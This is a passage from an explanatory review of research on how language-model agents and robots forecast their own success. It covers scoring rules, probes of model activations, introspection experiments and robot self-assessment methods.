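The agent cannot change p(1 − p) by changing its forecast. The last term is never positive and is zero only when c = p, so the agent earns the most on average by forecasting the true probability. If p is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, a forecast of 0 earns 0.70, and a forecast of 0.9 earns 0.43.

Many similar rewards lack this property. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y, the average reward would be 1 − p + c(2p − 1). When p is 0.3, this average rises as c falls, so the agent would do best by forecasting 0, as if failure were certain.

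In practice, the choice of reward formula made little difference to how well the agent ranked its chances on WebShop. Six rewards, including the plain distance, produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals. Training without any reward for the forecast produced only 0.56. These results are consistent with the calculation, because AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

### Separating difficulty, position and foresight

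Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts, with one attempt per task. AUROC rose in all three environments:

| Basis for the forecast | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Agent after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Agent after training, with the effect of step number and output length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

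The third row gives reason for caution about the second, because a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained agent in two of the three environments.

Such a simple formula can work because failed attempts often last longer. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 30. A forecaster that uses only the step number could start with a high forecast and lower it at each step. Comparing each of the 10 steps from the success with each of the 30 from the failure gives this forecaster an AUROC of 0.83. But it gives both attempts the same forecast at step 5, and at every other step they share, so it can't predict which one will succeed.

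The trained agent's forecasts contained information beyond step number and output length. With the effects of both removed, they still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

The starting figures also overstate the gain. The untrained agent often failed to write a readable forecast, and Hathidara counted each missing one as 50 per cent. In one WebShop test, only 8 per cent of its forecasts were readable. When Hathidara counted only the readable forecasts, the untrained agent's AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. The WebShop result is also imprecise because it is based on about 20 steps from successful attempts.

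An agent's forecast can be higher in successful attempts because the task is easy, because the attempt is at a stage more common among successes, or because this particular attempt is going well. Only the last is foresight about the attempt itself. To separate these causes, Hathidara started again from the untrained model, trained it while it acted in ALFWorld instead of on recorded attempts, and had it attempt each of 128 new tasks several times. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of stage.

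The table gives AUROCs for the agent before training and the range for four versions of the training:

| Comparison | What can raise the score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all steps | Difficulty, position and foresight | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| All tasks, first three steps | Mainly difficulty and foresight | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Average forecast for each task, first three steps | Difficulty | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
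| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | Mainly foresight | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task and step | Foresight | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The trained agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at recognising which attempts at a given task would fail. Before training, its most likely forecast at the first step was exactly 50 for every task in a sample of 64. After training, its first-step forecasts distinguished easier tasks from harder ones, before it had received any response to its actions.

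Hathidara chose the fourth comparison in advance as the main test of foresight, and none of the four versions passed it. The comparison with the untrained agent depends on only 7 to 13 tasks, because a task is informative only if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it, both before and after training. Even so, given the confidence intervals, an improvement of more than about 0.06 is unlikely.

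The training method is a likely explanation. In each round, the agent made six attempts at a task. If all six failed, the reward pushed every forecast for that task down. This taught the agent that the task was hard, but gave it no good attempt to compare with a bad one.

Recognising hard tasks is still useful. Among the 10 per cent of early steps with the highest forecasts, 56 to 66 per cent belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49 per cent before training. Among all early steps, the figure was 20 per cent. The training didn't reduce the agent's success rate.

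Training reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts. Always forecasting 5.7 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

The TextWorld results hinted at real foresight. Among attempts at the same task, the AUROC for the first three steps rose by 0.07. But it reached only about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance level, and Hathidara could not rule out that the rise came from the agent writing more readable forecasts. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly in ALFWorld, but the gain could be due to chance. These are small models in simple environments, and each version of the live training ran only once, so the results may not apply to the most capable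 agents.

Before training, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word predicted success better than its written forecasts did. Its output probabilities therefore contained some information that those forecasts did not. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations can be even more informative.

### Progress judged in hindsight

With Hathidara's method, the agent finds out only whether each attempt succeeded. In another approach, the agent looks back over a finished attempt and judges how far it had got at each step. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed a version called RePro in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*. RePro uses progress estimates rather than success forecasts, and the two can differ because an agent may have completed 90 per cent of a task and have no chance of completing the rest.

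Ma and colleagues first tested what happens when an agent estimates its progress before each action and then sees that estimate when choosing what to do. They used 256 WebShop tasks and two models without further training:

| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimates | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Progress estimates before each action | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| The same, guided by examples annotated in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |
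| The same, guided by examples with random progress figures | 57.8% | 45.3% |

Merely asking both agents to estimate their progress lowered their success rates by about 5 percentage points on average. In one case, the agent treated a product's colour as already selected when it was only available, and estimated its progress at 80 per cent. With guidance from the annotated examples, it described the colour as available and estimated its progress at 45 per cent. A mistaken estimate can lead the agent to take a wrong next step once the estimate is part of its instructions.

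The examples came from successful attempts. The same model, knowing how each attempt ended, had written a progress figure and a short reason for each step. Even examples with random figures and invented reasons raised success slightly above the level without progress estimates, so some of the benefit came simply from seeing examples.

Progress estimates did not harm every model. In a similar test on three small Qwen models, they slightly raised the success of two and lowered that of the third.

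RePro builds this hindsight into training, in four steps:

1. The agent carries out the task and estimates its progress before each action.
2. When the attempt ends, the agent learns the outcome and reviews the full record.
3. It writes a new progress estimate for every step.
4. The training rewards success, actions that advanced the task according to the new estimates, and agreement between the original estimates and the new ones.

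A larger model first supplies some annotated examples so that the agent learns the format. After that, the agent produces its own hindsight estimates.

Ma and colleagues compared RePro with training that asked for progress estimates but did not use hindsight. On WebShop, RePro raised average success from 67.2 to 76.1 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 68.2 to 79.7 per cent for one with 3 billion, and from 74.7 to 80.5 per cent for one with 7 billion. The initial examples account for part of the gain. With those examples but without the hindsight rewards, each model's best result was about 5 to 7 points lower than its best with RePro.

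These are improvements in task performance, and the evidence for better self-assessment is weaker. Ma and colleagues report that the average gap between progress estimates in successful and failed attempts grew from 1.1 to 31.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model. But they compared the other agent's live estimates with RePro's hindsight estimates, which the agent wrote after learning the outcome. They also told the agent that the last step of a successful attempt should be near 100. One would expect a large gap under those conditions even if the agent could not have recognised a failing attempt while it was under way.

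## What internal signals contain and what the system can report

A system can contain information about a coming failure without reporting it, as the output probabilities of Hathidara's untrained agent showed. A system may also fail to use such information when it acts.

Consider a freezer that stores vaccines. Its controller logs the temperature of the compressor every minute. The compressor has now run hot for three days, as it did before each of its last two breakdowns. But the controller's rules refer only to the temperature inside the cabinet, so the controller changes nothing, and the display looks normal until the compressor stops. Other designs would handle the same reading differently:

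| Design | Present | Used | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller only logs the compressor's temperature | Yes | No | No |
| A rule slows a hot compressor, but the display doesn't show it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The display shows the temperature, but no rule refers to it | Yes | No | Yes |

A technician could predict the next breakdown by comparing the log with the dates of past ones. The controller has neither the dates nor any instruction to compare them with the log, so it can't make this prediction. Researchers do something similar to the technician when they use a probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information from a language model's internal activations.

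### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it calculates a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. To find out whether these numbers reveal a coming mistake, a researcher could:

1. Give the model 1,000 questions and save its activations at the end of each question, before it starts to answer.
2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
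3. Use 800 of the questions to train a probe to tell from the activations which answers were right.
4. Score the other 200 questions with the probe and calculate its AUROC.

One of the simplest probes needs only two averages, one of the activations before right answers and one of those before wrong answers. It scores a new question by how far its activations lie towards the "right" average:

Score = (h − m) · w / |w|

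Here h is the new set of activations, w is the "right" average minus the "wrong" average, and m is the midpoint between them. Suppose each set had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, and one with (1.2, 0) scores −0.8, so the model is more likely to get the first one right. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

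A probe can score well for uninteresting reasons, so researchers add controls. They retrain it on shuffled labels, which should bring its AUROC down to 0.5. They keep all attempts at the same task together, either in training or in testing, so that recognising a task can't raise the probe's score. They also compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the text of the question, and test the probe on kinds of question that weren't in its training data.

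A probe that passes all these tests shows that someone with a record of past outcomes can decode the information. A researcher still has to change the activations to see whether the model uses the information in its behaviour, and question the model to see whether it can report it.

### Predicting an answer before the model gives it

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the chance of answering it correctly. The models learned to do this from graded answers, as a probe does. Their estimates were good on familiar kinds of question and partly carried over to new kinds, where they were poorly calibrated.

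Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a two-average probe for each model on trivia questions, then applied it to other subjects without retraining. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor trained on the text of the same trivia questions, without access to the model's activations. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models:

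| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The probe did slightly worse than the text predictor on familiar questions, so its score there could have come from detecting which questions are hard. Its results on the next three subjects are better evidence that the activations contain information specific to the model, since the text predictor did much worse on them.

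The probe failed on the mathematics problems, which take several steps of reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on those problems did reasonably well, so the activations contained relevant information. It was in a different form from the information about trivia, and a probe trained on one kind of question did not work on the other.

Stated confidence was usually a much poorer guide than the probe, but on simple arithmetic, the confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the probe. Some models also wrote "I don't know" despite instructions to answer, and the questions where they did so tended to get even lower probe scores than those they answered wrongly. This suggests a connection between what the probe reads and what the model does, but it is only a correlation.

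Similar signals exist for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, before the model had written any of it. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, against 0.66 for a predictor that used only prompt length. But prompt length is a weak measure of difficulty, so much of the probe's score may still come from recognising hard tasks.

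### Reading the state of a program

An agent that repairs software edits the program many times, and each edit may make it better or worse. For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 attempts by two open models at 1,231 repair tasks. They tested every version of each program and trained probes to detect from the model's activations whether the current version was correct.

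The best probe had an AUROC of 0.83, and with shuffled labels the probes' AUROC fell to 0.50. When Silva and colleagues applied probes trained on one benchmark to the other, the AUROC for full and partial correctness fell by 0.04 to 0.09.

They also trained probes to predict whether the program would be correct some number of steps later. For one of the models, the figures were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
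|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agent anticipates programs it has not yet written, but there are simpler explanations. The median attempt had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program 25 steps later was often the same program, or one that still failed the same tests. A probe that recognised hard tasks would also score above chance at any distance. Shuffling the labels doesn't test either explanation, because it removes every real pattern.

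They write that "decodability is not causality". They used probes to show that the activations carry information about the program's correctness, but did not test whether the agent relies on that information when deciding what to edit.

### Hard tasks or failing attempts?

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested the "hard task" explanation directly. They give the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor that ignores the attempts and gives each task its own failure rate scores as follows:

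- The 20 attempts contain 10 failures and 10 successes, which make 100 pairs.
- In 81 pairs, a failure on the hard task meets a success on the easy one. The predictor ranks all of these correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task. The predictor gives them the same score, so these ties add 9.
- In the last pair, a failure on the easy task meets a success on the hard one, and the predictor gets it wrong.

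Its AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90, even though it can't tell a good attempt at either task from a bad one. The problem is worse with hundreds of tasks. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9 per cent of the pairs compared different tasks or different models.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then took attempts recorded by Silva and colleagues, ten per task, and trained probes on the activations after one, three, five or ten turns to predict whether the attempt would succeed. When they compared only attempts at the same task by the same model, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, barely better than guessing. For the second model, the data made a true value above about 0.55 unlikely but did not rule out 0.53.

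The probes worked as intended, since they scored 1.0 when given a feature that contained the answer. The activations also revealed which software project the agent was working on and how much text it had processed. But when all tasks were pooled, a predictor using only text length and the number of turns beat the best probe.

These results don't contradict those of Silva and colleagues, because whether a program works now is a different question from whether an attempt will eventually succeed. They do cast doubt on *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that probes can predict an agent's failure from its first round of interaction, earlier than simple measures of its visible behaviour can. Ruan, Huang and colleagues tested three small models in a crafting game and in WebShop, and used the predictions to stop attempts that looked hopeless.

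Ruan and colleagues' system checks each attempt after each of the first six rounds. Each additional check can wrongly stop more attempts that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98 per cent of the successful attempts through, between 96 and 98 per cent pass both, depending on whether the checks stop the same ones. The researchers therefore set the thresholds jointly, so that about 90 per cent of the successful attempts would pass all six checks. With these thresholds, the agents generated between 25 and 60 per cent less text.

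The savings in text are real, but a system could achieve them without foresight about a particular attempt, by recognising that a task is hopeless and giving up early. Ruan and colleagues tested the probes on new tasks but did not compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.

The difference matters when someone has a fixed budget and wants to solve as many tasks as possible. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this with recorded attempts. With a budget of two million tokens, one model solved 162 of 500 tasks when the software favoured those that another model had found easy and that needed few tokens to attempt. It solved 53 when the software took the tasks in turn. Stopping attempts early gave no further benefit. For one model, it would have helped only if the AUROC within tasks had reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

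There is some evidence that internal signals reflect more than a task's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a measure of question difficulty in predicting whether an answer was right. But they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

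The signal can also get stronger as an attempt goes on. In another dataset, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the agent's visible behaviour, and their AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. AUROC was higher for weaker models. Across 17 models in a third dataset, it was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Each model had only about 60 pairs of attempts, so the individual figures are rough, but the trend was statistically significant. Strong models may make fewer of the obvious errors that show an attempt is failing.

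### Reading progress and changing it

Language models are bad at estimating how long their own work will take, but their activations contain a better signal of how far they have got. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model mathematics problems and labelled every token of the reasoning with its relative position, so the 300th token of 1,200 got the label 0.25.

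A probe trained on these labels could estimate the position from the activations, and the estimates were smooth enough to use for a progress bar. A probe that also used earlier tokens did better, including on a set of problems not used in training.

The training data came only from completed reasoning. A model stuck in a loop has no correct position to learn, because the total length is unknown. The bar also measures position, not correctness.

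Eisenstadt and colleagues then tested whether the signal affects the model's behaviour by shifting the activations in the direction that the probe associates with more progress. One problem was to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The unaltered model kept generating doubts about its own reasoning and had not finished after 2,048 tokens. The altered model gave the right answer, 720, after 806 tokens of reasoning.

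This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the direction can influence the model's output. But it doesn't show that the model normally uses information about its own progress. Eisenstadt and colleagues made the change in the last layer, close to where the model produces its next token. The shift may simply have made concluding words more likely, which could end the output early even if the model used no information about its progress.

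*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar intervention. Moderate shifts made the reasoning longer or shorter, and small ones changed accuracy by only about 1 per cent. Larger shifts made the model repeat itself. So a signal that controls when a model stops may contain little information about whether its answer is right.

### What models can report

Confidence is only one thing a model can report, and asking about something else may reveal more. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals.

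Effort and ability ratings usually predicted mistakes better than confidence ratings did. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best of several ratings, picked after seeing the results, will look better partly by luck. But in a separate analysis, effort added information that confidence didn't contain. Effort ratings were most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better when the model had to recall facts. Averaging all the ratings made the predictions worse.

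A model's effort rating might draw on some internal signal of difficulty, or on features of the text, such as a complicated question or a long answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring. The result is useful either way, but it doesn't show that the models were reporting on their internal states.

To test that, an experimenter needs to know what the internal state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic set that state himself. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

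Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, noticed and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones disrupted its replies. When Lindsey injected nothing, it almost never claimed to notice a thought.

One alternative explanation is that the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no such effect. Another explanation is that the model detects only that something is unusual, then names the right concept because the injected pattern makes related words more likely. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept. This rules out the model having learned of the concept by reading its own text, but does not fully rule out the second explanation.

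*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) set a stricter test. It compared models' judgements of sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences. If a model could access its own probabilities, its judgements should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, but the study found no such advantage. The experiment on predicting behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves* had a similar outcome.

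Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, found no agreed meaning of the term for language models. Some researchers apply it to any model that reviews and revises its answer, while others require an assessment based on internal representations. The survey lists some studies that found something like metacognition and others that found confidence judgements still far from adequate.

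Psychologists measure how well someone performs a task separately from how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Liu and colleagues describe a ratio that compares the two, so that a model doesn't appear self-aware just because it is good at the task.

### From the present state to the outcome

Even with perfect access to its present state, a system could not always predict how its task will end. Suppose an agent can repair a program in either of two files. Only one repair will work, and the agent chooses at random at step 8. At step 3, the attempts that will succeed and those that will fail may have identical activations. The best possible forecast is then a 50 per cent chance of success for every attempt, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 within the task. The near-chance results of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues may therefore have arisen because the probes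 missed something in the activations or because the outcomes were not yet determined.

Low confidence can also underestimate an agent's chance of completing the task, even when it is accurate about the current line of search, because agents like those in *Last Step Matters* may switch to a better line.

Much of what decides an outcome is also outside the system. The hospital robot's internal state at 15:30 contained nothing about the lift that would break down at 15:33. Predicting an outcome from an internal signal relies on a pattern that a person or training process has learned from past cases, and that pattern can change while the signal stays the same. If the technician replaces the freezer's compressor with a model that normally runs hotter, the reading that preceded two breakdowns may now be harmless.

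## Noticing that the conditions for success no longer hold

The rule that a hot compressor will soon break down was reliable until a technician replaced the compressor. Forecasts of success also depend on conditions that can change. When the hospital robot left the ward, its 95 per cent chance of catching the courier depended on the building matching the robot's model, which included a working lift. Three minutes later, the lift was no longer working.

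### What a forecast takes for granted

Call success S, and let A mean that all the assumptions behind the forecast hold. The chance of success is then:

P(S) = P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × (1 − P(A))

P(S | A) is the chance of success if the assumptions hold, and P(S | not A) is the chance if at least one of them fails. Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.20, and there is a 60 per cent chance that all the assumptions hold:

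P(S) = 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65

A robot that reports a 95 per cent chance of success overstates its chances by 30 points, even if its calculations are correct. A 60 per cent chance that all its assumptions hold is not especially pessimistic, because ten independent assumptions that are each 95 per cent likely to hold have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of all holding.

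Rearranging the formula shows where the 30 points come from:

Overstatement = (1 − P(A)) × (P(S | A) − P(S | not A)) = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

The error is large only when the assumptions are doubtful and the task depends on them. If the building had a second lift, and the robot still succeeded 85 per cent of the time when an assumption failed, the overstatement would be 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 percentage points.

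A designer who knows these figures could simply tell the robot to report 65 per cent every time. That removes the overconfidence, but it doesn't help anyone tell a good trip from a bad one. The Brier score (lower is better) shows the difference:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% on every trip | 0.318 |
| 65% on every trip | 0.228 |
| 95% when the assumptions hold, 20% when they don't | 0.093 |

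To make the last kind of forecast, the robot needs an assumption monitor, which checks during the task whether the conditions its plan or forecast relies on still hold.

### Checking a list of assumptions

Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich of Brigham Young University argued in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* that a robot can assess itself better if it has information on how well its models and decision methods fit the world. Cao, Gautam and colleagues developed this idea into a working method in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023).

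In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to reach its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera. One program drew a map from the camera image, another planned a path, and a third steered. The researchers listed what each program took for granted. The mapping program relied on the robot being the only blue object in view, the planner on nothing else moving, and the steering program on the robot going straight when told to. The method then works as follows:

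1. Small programs check the assumptions while the robot drives, and each returns a score. The newest reading gets 70 per cent of the weight, so a sudden change shows up quickly.
2. Two more checks measure the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered. These can reveal problems that nobody listed.
3. The planner estimates the remaining time as if every assumption held.
4. The software searches a record of past runs for the moments with the most similar scores, and looks up how much longer than planned the robot took from there.
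5. It applies those ratios to the current plan. The success forecast is the share of similar moments that would meet the time limit, with closer matches counting for more.

Suppose the time limit is 220 seconds, the robot has used 60, and the planner expects it to need another 100, which would get it there in 160. But in the five most similar moments on record, the rest of the trip took 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4 times as long as planned. At those rates, the robot would take 170, 190, 210, 240 or 300 seconds in total. Three of the five times are within the limit, so if all five count equally, the forecast chance of arriving in time is 60 per cent.

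The method looks up what happened when the assumptions were in a similar state, instead of estimating P(A) directly. This also accounts for violations that slow the robot without stopping it.

To build the record, Cao and colleagues made the camera image noisy or distorted, changed the robot's speed, and made it drift to one side. They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, using two mazes as past experience and two for testing. In three further runs, conditions changed about a minute after the start. They also tried the method on a simpler simulated maze and on a real robot arm that arranged blocks, and report accurate predictions across the three studies. However, the main navigation test used new mazes with kinds of fault the forecaster already had data on, so it shows less about how well the method works on new kinds of fault.

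A list of assumptions can also point to a reason as well as a probability. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) used the same kind of self-assessment to explain a robot's behaviour.

### Confidence from simulated outcomes

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) doubts that designers can list and check every assumption. A complex system depends on a huge number of them, and no one knows in advance which will matter. Checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Also, a broken assumption doesn't always cause failure.

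They propose "machine self-confidence", which starts from the likely outcomes instead. Their example is a driverless truck that must deliver doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Before the truck leaves, its software:

1. takes a model of the roads, the truck's movements and the gang's behaviour
2. works out a plan that should earn the most points, for instance with 1,000 for a delivery, −1,000 for being caught and −100 for each step spent on the road
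3. simulates the plan many times, 10,000 in one example, and records each total
4. compares the totals with a standard set by a person, such as zero points
5. converts the comparison into a score from −1 to 1

In its simplest form, the score is:

Confidence = (gain − shortfall) / (gain + shortfall)

The gain is the average amount by which the totals exceed the standard, counting any total below it as zero. The shortfall is the average amount by which they miss it, counted in the same way. Here are three examples with the standard at zero:

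| Simulated totals | Chance of beating the standard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in half the runs, −5 in the other half | 50% | 0.67 |
| 5 in half the runs, −25 in the other half | 50% | −0.67 |
| 1 in 90% of runs, −45 in the other 10% | 90% | −0.67 |

This score accounts for the size of gains and losses, so it is not a forecast of success. An owner may care about those sizes, but the phrases used to report the score can mislead. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations of each task and translated a score of this kind into a phrase. Anything from 0.25 to 0.75 became "good confidence". That would include the first row of the table, where the robot fails half the time. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that uses only how often the totals beat the standard. Researchers have turned that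 version into probabilities and scored them against actual outcomes.

A poor score may come from a hard task or from a bad plan, so a second measure compares the truck's planner with a stronger one that uses more computing. On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the reference planner, which looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, where the reference looked 25 moves ahead, only the planners that looked 22 and 28 ahead matched it. A planner that did well on the small network would therefore have fallen far short of the reference on the large one. The truck does not have to run the stronger planner on every new network, because a model trained on 341 random networks can predict how well the stronger planner would do.

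The two measures have to be read together. When Israelsen and colleagues simulated a planner that had not finished its calculations, every total was below zero and the confidence score fell to −1. The score was correct, but someone who saw only that score might have blamed the roads instead of the unfinished calculations.

These reports can help people make decisions. In an online experiment, 255 participants decided whether to authorise or cancel each of a truck's deliveries, and earned more when the truck succeeded. Those who saw both measures completed more deliveries on average than those who saw one or neither. Because the deliveries were simulated, this is weaker evidence about cases where the truck's model doesn't match the real world.

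Both measures assume the model is correct, so they estimate the formula's P(S | A). Israelsen and colleagues outline a third measure that would test the model by comparing its predictions with what the truck observed. Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent chance that the gang will wait at a junction instead of giving chase, but the truck's sensors find the gang waiting five times in a row. If the occasions are independent, the chance of this under the model is 1 in 100,000, so the gang has probably changed its tactics. Researchers have already used a simple measure of surprise to make exploring robots reassess themselves when their environment changes.

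This test needs observations, so it can't help before the truck's first delivery on a new road network. Until then, the truck's confidence depends on the designer's description of the world. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) states that people can rely on a robot's trust in itself only if that trust reflects how well the robot's models, data and algorithms fit the task.

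### Learning to predict failure

A designer can also train a monitor on recordings of what happened before past successes and failures, without listing assumptions or simulating outcomes. The monitor learns which patterns tended to come before a failure, and then runs alongside the robot.

Cao and colleagues trace this approach through research on "robotic introspection". In 2016, Daftry and colleagues proposed a monitor separate from the robot's control system. A neural network extracted patterns from the camera images over time, and a simple classifier used these patterns to estimate how likely the images were to make the robot fail. Kuhn and colleagues later used data on the motion of automated vehicles to predict disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving.

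A monitor's input affects what it can catch. A monitor that reads camera images could flag glare before the robot makes a mistake. One that reads the vehicle's motion can respond to problems that no camera shows, such as a worn tyre, but only after they have begun to affect the driving.

The probes that Ruan and colleagues used on language-model agents work on the same principle. They may recognise only that a task is hard, and a robot's monitor can share this weakness. For example, it might learn that a certain corridor is difficult and give the same warning on every trip through it.

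Learned monitors also have no data on situations outside their training, although some systems check for such situations. Burghouts and colleagues, whose work Cao and colleagues also describe, designed a robot that first judges whether its surroundings are familiar. If they are, it estimates its ability from earlier experience; otherwise, it asks a person. This is a sensible response to missing data, but it works only if the robot recognises that the place is unfamiliar and someone who knows the answer is available.

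### From a fault to its consequences

A robot that has detected a fault still has to work out which later actions will fail because of it. Feltovich and colleagues found that machines lacked this ability to see what their current state implies. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Tufts University that is designed to predict these failures.

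One robot drives between tables and collects parts with a gripper. Its software records how often each action succeeds in each of four conditions: working normally, without motor power, with a badly jammed gripper, and with a slightly jammed one. After each action, the software compares the latest outcomes with these records and selects the condition that best explains them. It then uses that condition's success rates for every action, including those the robot hasn't tried since the fault appeared.

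A calculation with made-up figures shows how much a single failure can reveal. Suppose closing the gripper works 98 per cent of the time normally and 2 per cent of the time when it is jammed, and that the chance of a jam was 5 per cent beforehand. After one failed attempt:

P(jam | failure) = (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.72

Every action that needs the gripper now looks doubtful. If picking up a box works 95 per cent of the time normally and never during a jam, the conditional formula gives 0.95 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.72, or about 27 per cent. The Tufts system would report zero, because it uses only the most probable condition. This is simpler, but it leaves out the 28 per cent chance that there is no jam.

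The software forecasts a plan's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of its steps, so one impossible step makes the whole plan impossible. Multiplying assumes the steps are independent, which Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes wrong, for example when an earlier step makes a later one easier.

They demonstrated the system in four situations:

- No fault. The robot gave itself a 77 per cent chance of fetching a large gear and 83 per cent for a small one. Asked to pick up "a gear", it took the small one.
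- Motor power cut. The robot had put its chance of fetching a gearbox part at 96 per cent. After two commands had failed, it lowered this to zero, although it had not tried to fetch the part.
- Gripper badly jammed. After failing to grasp a screw, the robot cut its chance of grabbing the gearbox part from 99 per cent to zero. Its chance of driving up to the small gear stayed at 100 per cent, since driving doesn't need the gripper.
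- Gripper slightly jammed. The robot could still grab the gearbox part but not a parts tray. From this combination it inferred that the gripper would close only partly, and when asked for "a gear" it now took the large one.

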